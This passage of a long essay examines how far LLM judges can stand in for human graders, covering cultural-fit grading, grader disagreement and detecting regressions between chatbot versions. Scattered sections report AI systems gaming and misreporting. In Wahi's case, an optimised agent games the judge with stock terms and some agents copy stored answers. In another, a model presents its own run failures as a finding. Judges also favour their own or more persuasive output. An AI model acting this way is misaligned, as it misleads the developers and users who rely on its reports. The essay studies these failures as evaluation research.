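In the three studies with good agreement, the judges mostly had the documented custom or the official answer to compare against, while in *JuICE* and the five-community study they had to judge without such a reference.

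| Study | Judge's task | Custom or answer supplied? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JuICE* | Find the errors in a response | No | Best F1 0.51 |
| Ochieng and colleagues | Score how well a story fits a culture | No | Correlation 0.26 to 0.89 |
| Vo and Koyejo | Grade one quality of an explanation | Usually | Correlation 0.72 to 0.81 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Grade the answer to a riddle | Yes | Kappa 0.79 to 0.84 |
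| Arif and colleagues | Check advice against a custom | Yes | Kappa 0.72 and 0.73 |

The numbers in the last column aren't directly comparable, but the pattern can't be due to newer judge models. *JuICE* and the five-community study both used strong models from 2026, while *CURE* used GPT-5 from 2025.

The riddles give the best evidence that supplying the answer makes up for a judge's missing knowledge. No model could solve more than 22% of the riddles from the Lumasaba community in Uganda or the Mongondow community in Indonesia. But the judges, which had the same information as the human annotators, agreed with them reasonably well in every community, and the lowest kappa was 0.65, for Swahili. Similarly, in the study by Krumdick and colleagues, when GPT-4o couldn't answer a finance question itself, it graded other answers to that question much better with a reference.

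The supplied answer is only part of the explanation. The judges in the five-community study had no documented customs to work from, yet their scores for the Luo and Hausa stories tracked the community's closely. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A judge in *JuICE* had to search a long response for anything that might be wrong, while a judge in *The Culture Within* had to check one piece of advice against one sentence. *CURE*'s prompt for connotation also narrows the search, because it names the symbol even though it has no separate field for the custom. A judge told that jasmine is a symbol in an Indonesian story might well recall its association with funerals, whereas the judges in *JuICE* had to notice the jasmine first.

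A cleaner test would give judges the same stories with and without a local reader's notes, as the finance study did with reference answers. It would also have to vary how specific the notes were. The experiment with Gemma in *JuICE* suggests that general descriptions of thick errors add little, but a specific note, such as one about jasmine, might help a great deal.

The human graders in these studies mostly worked from the same documented answers as the judges, so the good agreement between them also means less than it first appears to. The three annotators in *CURE* can't have had personal experience of more than a hundred countries, so they too were largely checking whether an explanation matched a written custom. As with the official fire-safety answers in South Korea, their agreement shows only that the judge can apply what someone has written down, not that the custom is right or that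 everyone in that culture accepts it.

Like other criteria, a written custom is most useful for a fixed set of questions, such as what to do with a present in Indonesia. Open-ended writing is much harder to prepare for, because nobody would think to write a rule about jasmine before a model had used it in the wrong place, and no list could cover every such association. A developer could collect the errors that local readers find in one version and have the judge look for them in the next, but the judge would still miss new kinds of error.

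A wrong description of a custom can also make a model's advice worse. Arif and colleagues told three small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, the opposite of the documented custom, for instance that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of advice that followed the real custom was 32 to 47 percentage points lower than when the researchers named only the country. The models had often learned the real custom. When the researchers blocked two of them from using the words of the false custom internally, the share returned to about what it had been without the false statement.

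These models were giving advice rather than grading it, but a judge whose rubric contains a stereotype or an outdated custom could easily make the same mistake. Training these models on examples with false customs raised their share of good advice in this situation to between 85% and 93%, even for countries not in the training examples. Similar training might make judges harder to mislead about customs they already know, but they would still have no way to tell whether a description of a custom they had never encountered was true.

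## Whose judgement counts as correct

A developer unsure about an Indonesian custom would normally ask Indonesians, but they may not all give the same answer. Experts disagree too; dietitians comparing two pieces of advice agreed with each other only 75% of the time. Supporters of the substitution view can therefore object that human verdicts are no more ground truth than a model's. How much this objection weakens the proxy view depends on why people disagree.

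### Careless errors, missing expertise and different standards

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when a grader skims a long answer and misses a wrong date. Combining grades works well for such mistakes. If three graders each independently make mistakes on 10% of answers, a majority vote is wrong on only about 3%.

Majority voting works badly when graders lack expertise, because they may all share the same false belief. Even if their errors are independent, voting can lower accuracy. If each of three graders is right on 40% of hard questions, the majority is right on about 35%. The developer needs better-informed graders.

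People can also notice the same things in an answer but judge it by different standards. If five readers give a story 2 out of 5 and another five give it 4, the average is 3, a score that no reader gave. Adding more readers from the same two groups would only make that average more precise. If one group were larger, a majority vote would discard the smaller group's standard.

A developer can often find the cause of a disagreement by having graders check their work again. Careless errors tend to disappear when the same person grades a second time. In *JuICE*, native speakers later acknowledged many errors they had missed at first, so they had probably overlooked them. Errors caused by gaps in knowledge tend to disappear when graders see the source. Disagreement that remains after both checks probably comes from different standards.

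### Three examiners and a missing citation

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found such a difference among qualified lawyers. In its mock Thai bar exam, 42 people and eight language models answered three essay questions on partnership and company law. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and official answers, and didn't know that some candidates were models.

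All three examiners marked the same 15 answers from 0 to 10, and so did Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each had the question, the official answer, the candidate's answer and the council's grading regulation. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

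| Answers | Three examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Ten answers to two of the questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five answers to the other question | −0.34 | 0.68 |

The whole gap came from one question. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. One of these answers received 1, 7 and 8 from the examiners and 5.5, 6 and 5.5 from the models. The regulation allows 0 to 1 for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning, 5 to 6 with acceptable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning, but it doesn't specify which range applies when an answer omits this section.

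Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the strict examiner gave all three answers a 1 or a 2, while the others gave them between 6 and 8. Lack of expertise is also unlikely, because the official answer named the section and all six graders noticed that it was missing but disagreed about how much that mattered. Three examiners are too few to show how common the strict reading is among Thai examiners.

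The three examiners' marks of 1, 7 and 8 average 5.3. A developer who used that average as the ground truth would consider the models' marks nearly perfect, although no examiner gave a mark between 2 and 6. A mark of 5.5 would also do better than all three examiners on this answer in the test that Calderon and colleagues designed, because whichever examiner the researcher sets aside, 5.5 is closer overall to the other two marks than that examiner's mark is.

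Akarajaradwong and colleagues then tested 26 models on the three disputed answers. Of these, 22 gave an average mark of at least 5, which the study counts as agreement with the two generous examiners. That category seems too broad, since the regulation separates "acceptable" from "good". But no model consistently applied the strict reading. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, giving two answers 1 or less and the third 5.5. A developer who chooses the judge that best matches the average of these examiners will tend to reject any model that grades like the strict one.

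Each of the three main models was also fairly consistent with itself when it marked the answers three more times. Alpha across the repeats was 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 0.945 for Gemini and 0.998 for Claude. The models' agreement with each other fell to 0.57 when they weren't given the regulation and 0.47 when they weren't given the official answer. The study did not test the examiners' consistency with themselves in the same way. Its figures are also imprecise because it used so few answers, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

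### Why agreement among models proves little

Three copies of one model would agree almost perfectly whether or not they were right. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

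Kohli calculated how many independent votes the nine judges were worth. If k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.39, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent votes.

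Some of these errors may be differences of standard, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the human labellers had disagreed. In about half of the errors shared by all nine judges, the judges saw a contradiction where most people didn't. The models may apply a broader definition of contradiction. Whether these are mistakes or differences of standard, the judges' agreement with each other doesn't show that most people would answer differently.

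Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are individually accurate, or that share a developer or base architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judges' errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to each company's higher-tier models. One explanation the paper suggests is that the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

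### American and Chinese annotators in *Jury Duty*

Standards can differ between whole groups as well as between individuals such as the strict Thai examiner. For *Jury Duty*, Lee and colleagues built 626 items, each an image with a question about it. Half of the images showed American subjects and half showed mainland Chinese counterparts, such as a celebratory meal in each country. The same image generator made them all, with matched lighting and composition. Three people who knew both cultures wrote the questions, which asked for opinions rather than facts and which people from the two countries might plausibly answer differently. In the paper's example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China tend to associate it with fresh prepared meals.

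Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The Americans rated the American images 2.2 points higher than the Chinese ones on average, while the Chinese annotators rated the Chinese images 0.85 points higher. Both groups recognised which culture an image came from, so confusion about unfamiliar subjects does not fully explain the disagreement.

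Six models then rated the same items. On American images, their ratings were on average 0.87 points away from the American annotators' and 1.10 from the Chinese annotators'. On Chinese images, the distances were 1.83 and 0.94. Lee and colleagues tested whether four changes would alter this pattern:

| Change | Effect on the judges |
|---|---|
| Prompt in Chinese or English | Very little |
| Persona (answer as an American or a Chinese person) | Ratings moved towards the named group, but on Chinese images five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese annotators |
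| Model from an American or a Chinese developer | American models leaned about 0.1 points less towards the Chinese annotators |
| Five rated examples in the prompt | Ratings of Chinese images moved slightly further from the Americans', even when Americans had rated the examples |

The examples probably failed because they didn't make the judges less generous. Each set included one example of every rating from 1 to 5, but the judges gave Chinese images no more 1s and 2s than before, and gave them more 5s.

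This generosity also makes it hard to conclude that models have Chinese tastes. On the items that divided the two groups, the Chinese annotators were generally more lenient, so any judge that avoids low marks would seem to agree with them. Lee and colleagues argue that a separate cultural lean remains after an American persona partly corrects the leniency. But even with the strictest American persona, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 only 22% to 27% of the time when the Americans' consensus was 2 or lower, so leniency could still explain much of the remaining lean.

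A judge's measured agreement with people depends on which people it is compared with, whichever way the judge leans. One developer might validate a judge with mostly American graders and another might validate the same judge with mostly Chinese ones. They would get different results, and both could report them as "agreement with people". Naming the graders' country may not be specific enough, since agreement within the five African communities in the diabetes study ranged from 0.33 to 0.81. The annotators in *Jury Duty* were fluent in both cultures, which Lee and colleagues think probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

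### Testing judges for consistency

If human grades are this uncertain, a developer might try to assess a judge without them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to do so: annotators are expensive, disagree with each other, miss subtle mistakes in long answers and favour answers that confirm their false beliefs.

Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders and can declare a tie. SAGE then calculates two scores:

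- the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places;
- the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30 per question, that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking.

The second score is meant to catch a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Feng and colleagues tested 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its verdict changed with the order of the answers on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when they all came from the same model. GPT-5-Chat's verdict changed on 14% and 44% of pairs, respectively. Having a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair reduced the changes by 16%. On the same-model answers, Gemini's second score was 4.1, but about 3.75 of that came from the verdicts that depended on order, so the second test added little for this model.

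A judge can pass both tests and still be useless. One that called every pair a tie would get perfect scores, and so would one that always preferred the longer answer. Feng and colleagues point out that an inconsistent set of verdicts must contain at least as many errors as the number of verdicts that would have to change to make it consistent, but it may contain more errors than that.

To show that SAGE also reflects accuracy, Feng and colleagues compared its scores with the judges' error rates on two established benchmarks and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. But people had annotated at least one of those benchmarks, so the case for doing without human labels rests partly on human labels. The 13 models also varied widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to get. SAGE can rule out an erratic judge, and Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run costs under $7.

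Feng and colleagues also conclude that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. Twenty graduate students took a smaller version of the test, and their verdicts changed between the two orders on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. But different students saw each order, so these figures measure disagreement between people. Students with different tastes could have produced them even if each student was perfectly consistent. The models' figures instead measure whether the same model gives the same verdict in both orders.

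### Reporting disagreement or settling it

Researchers have suggested several ways to use human grades when graders disagree. One is to report how the grades are distributed. A developer who sees grades of 1, 7 and 8 has a reason to look at the answer, because the graders disagreed about it, but an average of 5.3 hides that disagreement.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a judge's results separately for items with high, partial and low human agreement. The paper reanalyses three collections of ratings from software engineering. On code summaries that all three human raters had marked differently for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median mark was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with each other was about zero, which made GPT-4-turbo seem better than people.

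But a human rater put in the judge's place had a similar advantage. Choosing items on which certain people disagree makes those people look unreliable and any outsider look good. Across all items, the original studies' best judges scored below a comparable human baseline on every criterion, though the gap for code readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better overall than those older judges. So human disagreement alone is not evidence that a model would grade better.

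Even a full distribution of ratings may not show why raters split. If half call a comment toxic and half don't, they may disagree, or each may find both answers reasonable and pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that forced choices can't distinguish these cases unless the instructions cover them, for example with a "maybe" option. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. The developer then decides how to treat ambiguous comments. A strict content filter, for example, might remove them all.

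This can change which judge looks best. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight models, the judge chosen by the usual method performed up to 30% worse than the one chosen with these fuller ratings. The size of the effect is uncertain because the toxicity data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the raters who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. In one analysis with five judges, the judge chosen by the usual method remained the best until that share reached 30%.

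Lee and colleagues recommend naming the population and reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. This is easy with two groups of five people. A product with users in 50 countries would need many more graders, and the developer would still have to decide what to do when the groups want different things.

Someone with authority can also settle the standard. The Thai Bar Council could rule that an answer loses three marks if it omits a decisive section, and an examiner who still gave that answer a 1 would then be wrong. The examiners in the study had not discussed how to apply the regulation, because the researchers wanted to measure the disagreement that such a discussion would have removed. A panel that had agreed on its rules would probably have done much better than 0.36. A company can appoint a panel of local editors, have them resolve difficult cases and treat their verdicts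 as its standard. The company should say who the editors are, because their verdicts don't make other readers' reactions mistaken.

A panel can't settle a matter of fact by voting, because a repealed rule stays repealed however the panel votes. A company could also adopt a model's verdicts as its standard, which might be sensible for something like house style. For cultural fit, doing so would change the question from whether Indonesian readers find a story natural to whether the story matches the model's representation of Indonesia.

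### Whether disagreement weakens the proxy view

The proxy view assumes that people are more reliable than the model judge in the final check before release. Carelessness and lack of expertise weaken that assumption, at least for a single or untrained grader. A strong model judge with the right source may well make fewer factual mistakes than a tired person without it. Anyone who holds the proxy view therefore has to specify who should do the check, how many people it needs, and what information they should have.

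People's different standards mainly undermine the claim that people supply one ground truth, and they don't make a model judge a better guide to what people think. The strict Thai examiner's reading was almost absent from 26 models, and the judges in *Jury Duty* could not reliably reproduce the American annotators' low ratings even when told to answer as Americans. A developer who wants to know whether both groups would accept an answer still has to ask both groups. Likewise, approval from three graders who share one standard doesn't show that everyone else would approve.

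## When a judge can detect that a new version is worse

Developers can't ask readers in every market about every change. A team may rewrite a chatbot's prompt several times in a day, and each time it mainly needs to know whether the new version is worse. On the proxy view, a judge can detect this even if people have to make the final decision. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone has gained weight, and a judge that passes too many answers might be just as useful for comparing versions. This works only if the judge can distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent and makes the same errors on both versions.

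### Capability tests and regression tests

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, describes two kinds of test for agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. A capability test contains tasks that the agent still mostly fails, so it shows whether the agent is improving. A regression test contains tasks that the agent already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. If the rate drops, a recent change has probably broken something. Once an agent passes nearly all the tasks in a capability test, developers can move those tasks to the regression test.

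One of the guide's examples is Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos. The company tests whether the agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. People graded the results at first. LLM judges now grade them using criteria the product team wrote, and people periodically check the judges. Descript runs separate sets of tests for quality and for regressions. The guide doesn't report how accurate these judges are, so the example is evidence that companies use judges this way, but not that the judges catch most regressions.

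Anthropic recommends grading with an ordinary program where possible. A program can check whether a flight reservation exists in a database, while a judge that reads only the conversation may have to rely on the agent's statement that it booked the flight.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 fails ten of every 100 good answers, so a single failure means little, whereas in conventional software testing it usually means that something is broken. The overall average can also hide a regression. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations are in Bengali and the share of acceptable Bengali answers drops from 80% to 40%, the overall figure falls by only two points. *CASPER* (2026) therefore looks for regressions in "slices", or groups of related test cases.

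*GRAFITE* (2026), a tool for tracking known problems across versions, averages the pass-or-fail verdicts of several judges and lets people override them. Overrides make individual scores more accurate, but they could bias the comparison if people check the new version's answers more carefully than the old one's.

### How much of a real change the judge shows

If a judge's error rates are the same for both versions, its score changes by the true change multiplied by its discrimination, which is 0.6 for the earlier example judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Suppose the share of acceptable answers falls from 80% to 75%. The judge passes 78% of the old version's answers and 75% of the new version's, so a fall of five points appears as a fall of three. The direction is right, but a smaller change is harder to distinguish from chance. The table shows how many answers a developer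 needs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, if each version answers different questions:

| True change | Change in the judge's score | Answers per version, perfect grading | Answers per version, this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 60% to 78% | 36 | 100 |
| 80% to 75% | 78% to 75% | 1,090 | 3,130 |
| 100% to 95% | 90% to 87% | 150 | 1,770 |

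Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. This is reasonable for a change as large as the one in the top row, although an imperfect judge needs more tasks. The bottom row resembles a regression test, and the judge's mistakes matter most there. With perfect grading, the old version never fails, so any failure by the new version is a warning. The judge wrongly fails a tenth of the old version's good answers, which makes a few real failures hard to notice.

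The judge may still cost less. At the prices Commey gives, using it to grade 3,130 answers from each version would cost about $60 to $310. If people graded perfectly, they would need to grade only 1,090 from each, but this would cost about $2,200.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested how well a judge compares customer-service agents. Simulated customers talked to 25 agents, built from 14 models at different settings, and a judge scored the conversations. The study compared these scores with a mostly rule-based check of whether each agent had completed the customer's task. When two agents' success rates on this check were at least ten percentage points apart, the judge preferred the worse agent less than 1% of the time. When the rates were closer, it preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, with a 95% interval of 12% to 50%. Some of those errors may come from chance variation in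 the measured success rates, which can put nearly equal agents in the wrong order.

The researchers also made one agent worse on purpose, for example by limiting how many steps it could take. Its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, and the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.54 to 0.21. The judge separated the working configurations from the broken ones perfectly. Bodhwani and colleagues call it "a regression and coarse-quality detector". That seems fair, but an agent that fails 95% of its tasks is easy to notice without a judge, and the result is little evidence that the judge would detect a fall of five points.

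### When the judge hides a regression

The table shows the same true fall of five points under three assumptions about the judge:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really acceptable | 80% | 75% |
| Judge's score if its error rates stay the same | 78% | 75% |
| Judge's score if it passes 90% of all answers, good or bad | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's score if it accepts 50% of the new version's bad answers, up from 30% | 78% | 80% |

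In the third row, the judge's discrimination is zero, so its score doesn't change however many answers it grades. Even with a discrimination of 0.1 (a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.2), a developer would need about 67,500 answers from each version to detect the fall reliably.

A judge may fail to detect that a new version makes more thick cultural errors, such as leaving out necessary cultural context. In *JuICE*, even the strongest judges missed most of these omissions. If a judge complains about missing context almost as often when nothing is missing, its discrimination for that error is close to zero. A new version could then replace every locally detailed story with one that might be set anywhere, and the score would barely change. A developer might take the steady score as evidence that the change was safe.

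A judge's score can also rise when the new version is worse. In the last row, the new version's mistakes are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The five-point fall in the share of good answers would by itself lower the score by three points. But a quarter of the new answers are bad, and the judge now accepts 50% of them instead of 30%, which adds five points, so the score rises by two.

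Even a small change in the judge's error rates can make a better version look worse. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with a better judge, whose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity 0.95. The new version is really two points better, but the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise its good answers than the old version's, so the new version appears a quarter of a point worse.

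In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether judges' error rates differ between versions of an agent. The study used 250 reported software problems and 35 coding agents, which ran the same software with different models or settings. It included 20 pairs of successive versions. Three judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, read each problem and the agent's proposed fix, and said whether the fix worked. Li compared their verdicts with the results of running the projects' own tests.

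When two agents failed on the same problem, all three judges were more likely to accept the stronger agent's fix. After allowing for differences between the problems, their acceptance rate for failed fixes was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the weaker half. A later test with eight agents built with different software found the same pattern. Stronger agents' mistakes presumably look more like correct work.

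On average, the judges overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points. In eight of 60 comparisons (three judges on 20 pairs), a judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement that the test results did not confirm. One change to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered its success rate by 0.4 points according to the tests, but raised it by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges. The tests can also be wrong, and when another model reviewed a sample of fixes that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, it disagreed with the tests on 23% of them.

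None of the 20 newer versions was significantly worse than its predecessor, so the study can't show how often judges miss a real regression. The pattern might make some regressions easier to see, because a change that makes an agent weaker in every respect may also make its mistakes less convincing, and the judge would then exaggerate the drop in quality. The greater danger is a version that writes more convincingly but gets more facts wrong, which could happen when a developer switches to a more fluent model that knows less about local law.

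Li also found that a judge reversed the ranking of two customer-service agents. On retail tasks, the agent built on GPT-4o had a success rate nine points lower than the one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-6 Sol judged the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points better. Part of the reason was a company rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent broke this rule constantly, but the official score didn't penalize this. About a third of the judge's explanations for rejecting the Claude agent's successful conversations mentioned the rule. The judge was arguably right to enforce it, but a developer who cared only about completed tasks and relied on the judge would have chosen the worse agent.

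### Why repeated optimisation makes this more likely

A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher may be selecting better answers or answers that the judge overrates. Suppose 75% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. A change that turns two of every 100 answers from bad to good raises the example judge's score by 1.2 points. Another change corrects no answers but makes the bad ones more persuasive, so the judge accepts 50% of them instead of 30%. This second change raises the score by five points, so the developer keeps it.

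Software that tries hundreds of prompts will probably come across such a change, though a team that tries three versions may never do so. Testing the winner on new questions doesn't solve the problem if the same judge grades the answers, because it will still accept persuasive mistakes as correct.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a case involving agents that review contracts and check compliance with company policies. Software repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt and kept changes that didn't lower the agent's score. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. Because this judge favoured certain terms, the software arrived at a prompt that made the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become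 no better at finding problems.

A fault in the scoring program caused another false improvement. The software, which was meant to improve a judge of code quality, replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no ratings, so the scoring program silently entered 3 out of 5 for everything. These scores happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ones had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the broken prompt was selected.

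Wahi's evidence has serious limitations. All the models came from one family, each result comes from a single run, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. A model produced the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code collections, and the systems are not public. The rise from 23.1% to 80.0% is also hard to interpret. A single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both percentages, but the sets that scored explanations had fewer than 20 each. Wahi may have used different cases before and after the change, or combined several sets. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

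A judge's written comments can also make a system worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested this with instructions containing requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit or a keyword. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses and then revised them after receiving different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Comments from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
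| No comments, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Comments from a judge that also saw the task | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

When the models revised using comments from the judge that hadn't seen the task, they met 90 requirements they had previously missed but failed 331 they had previously met. When told only to revise, they newly met 98 and newly failed 56. On a subset of 300 responses that went through the process three times, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

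Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but some might show it the user's request without the company's instructions to the chatbot. The researchers imitated this by removing only the checkable requirements from the request shown to the judge, and one round of comments still lowered the share by eight points. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, comments from a judge that saw only the response lowered the share by nine points.

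Feedback from an uninformed judge was sometimes better than none. On arithmetic problems, the share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 85% when the model revised with comments from a judge that hadn't seen the problem, but to 69% when it was told only to revise. The models in these experiments followed bad advice rather than learning to please the judge, as Wahi's agent did. But a developer who used the same uninformed judge to score the revisions would probably have missed much of the damage, because the judge didn't know what the task required.

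### Conditions for trusting the comparison

The judge model, its prompt and its rubric need to stay the same while the chatbot changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced judges of research proposals with newer models from the same families. The new Qwen judge was more lenient, while the new Gemma judge was stricter on proposals written to test it. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the main set of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30% changed. A developer who updates the judge and the chatbot together can't tell which one changed the score. If the old judge is no longer available, the new one has to grade both versions of the chatbot.

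An unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. When Li had the three judges grade the same fixes again later, they gave the same verdict 88% to 92% of the time. Grading the old version again alongside the new one is therefore safer than reusing its stored score. For pairwise comparisons, the judge should see the answers in both orders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

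Both versions should also answer the same questions, so that one doesn't score higher just because it got easier ones. Suppose the new version gets eight questions in 100 wrong that the old one got right, and three right that the old one got wrong. With perfect grading, a developer would need about 340 shared questions to detect this five-point fall, compared with 1,090 separate questions for each version. With the example judge, the reduction is proportionally smaller, from 3,130 separate questions for each version to about 2,380 shared ones, because sharing questions doesn't remove the judge's own errors. This assumes that the judge's errors on the two answers to a question are unrelated.

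A steady score is reassuring only if the judge would have detected a problem. To check this, a developer can take answers that people have approved, plant errors in some of them, and count how many the judge catches. The errors should be ones that matter for the product, such as a repealed rule in an answer about tenancy or the scent of jasmine in the wrong Indonesian scene. If the judge flags the altered answers hardly more often than the unaltered ones, it can't detect that kind of regression.

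The developer should plant errors in both versions' answers. Li points out that a fixed set of old answers can show whether the judge has changed, but not whether the new version's mistakes are harder to spot. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.7 to 0.5 takes about 90 planted errors per version. The test may still understate the problem, because a mistake a person inserts may be easier to spot than one the model makes naturally.

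Wahi detects cheating with a different kind of planted case, whose reference answer is one that no honest agent would give, such as calling an ordinary full stop a serious contract violation. Some agents had copied stored answers from earlier tests, including the answer to a case like this. They scored 100% on a set of contract questions, compared with 68% for the same agent without access to the stored answers.

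After a large change, such as a different underlying model, a new language or many rounds of optimisation, people need to grade new samples from both versions. Yan, in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, recommends grading new samples periodically even without such a change. Reusing the judge's error rates measured on the old version is a poor substitute, and in Li's coding study it raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

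A small check can detect only a large regression. When Li compared two versions on 80 shared problems using the test results, the 95% interval was about 15 points wide, and adding the judge's verdicts narrowed it by only 5%. A human check of that size would probably detect a 15-point drop but could easily miss a 5-point one.

Some of these checks should cover changes that the judge rates as clear improvements. A team that releases those automatically and investigates only the doubtful ones will not find out if the judge's approval stops predicting better results. Schultzberg suggests testing a random sample of the approved changes on users.

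## Which decisions should rest on human evaluation

Human grading is expensive, so developers have to choose which decisions to use it for. In the essay pilot by Dev and colleagues, human grading cost $300, while a model graded the same material for 19 cents. Medical or legal experts usually cost more. The money is best spent where a wrong decision would do harm that is hard to undo and where people notice things that cheaper measurements miss. Two studies from 2026 indicate how much people notice.

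### Two models with the same benchmark score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on it. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

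*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round that Epoch ran in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both produced work that met 65% of the items in the rubric. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

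An expert reader can catch mistakes that a model judge might miss. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that read only the final report might well have accepted this, because the numbers were real but misinterpreted.

The index and the human grades also changed differently between the rounds. In October GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index (169 to 166), although people gave them the same score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. If the two rounds are comparable, the newer Astra gained about five points on the index without getting any better at Epoch's work.

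Some of the 17-point gap may be chance, since one bad result can shift an average over so few tasks a lot. The gap also reflects what one employer wants. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on benchmark scores alone when choosing between two models for open-ended work. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade.

This gap is evidence about benchmarks and has little bearing on LLM judges. Hong's other main finding, that models preferred their own output to better human work, is more relevant to judges. A team that asks a model whether the model's work can replace a person's is therefore likely to get too favourable an answer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse. Using a judge from another company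 avoids the most direct form of the problem, but the judge may still share some errors with the system it evaluates.

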